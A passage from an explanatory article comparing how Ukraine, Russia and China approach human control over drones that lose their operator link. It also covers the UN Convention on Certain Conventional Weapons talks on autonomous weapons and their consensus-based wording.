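Ukrainian officials have said they want people to keep making the decision to engage. This matches the usual practice CSIS describes, in which a commander decides on each strike. Terminal guidance fits this position because people still choose the target. A drone that searches for a target after losing its link doesn't fit, unless choosing the search area counts as the decision to strike.

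The clearest sign of change in 2026 came when former defense minister Fedorov disclosed the tests in Crimea, where the systems select their own targets. Ukraine doesn't seem to have published a rule comparable to the American directive, so it is hard to tell whether the tests are an exception or a new policy. Lost links are a plausible reason for the tests, because much of Crimea is beyond the reach of current fibre-optic cables. Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is another.

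Russia has argued at the UN that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form human control takes. Under that policy, it could remove the antenna from a Molniya drone without changing any rule. CSIS describes Russia as developing its V2U drone without the ethical and regulatory limits that Western countries have, but cites no Russian rule on lost links. Ukrainian jamming is a good explanation for the missing antennas, but it is an inference from the drones, since Russia has given no known official reason.

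In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China listed five features of the weapons it would prohibit, one being that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A drone without a link to its operator has that feature. But the prohibition would apply only to weapons with all five, including the ability to learn and expand their own capabilities, so it would cover few if any existing weapons. In 2022, China described acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time. A drone without a link doesn't fit that description, but an air defence gun with an off switch does, however little time its crew has to use it. China hasn't published an operational directive as detailed as the American one, so these papers are a poor guide to what its forces would do under heavy jamming.

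### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and in a formal expert group since 2017. The group works by consensus, so Russia, China or the United States alone can block a rule. In 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and three, including Russia, voted against.

In 2023, the expert group agreed on measures that rely mainly on prior control, such as limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. A drone that loses its link can still stay within all of these limits if someone programmed them in and it can work out its position without satellite navigation. In later drafts, the group calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like the American standard, this wording doesn't set a minimum time for a person to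 decide, so it could allow an automatic gun to defend a ship.

Those terms predate the 2026 sessions, which were meant to complete a text for a review conference in November, so the final wording may differ. Russia would find it much harder to accept a rule requiring a working link until impact than limits set before launch, because it already flies drones without such a link.
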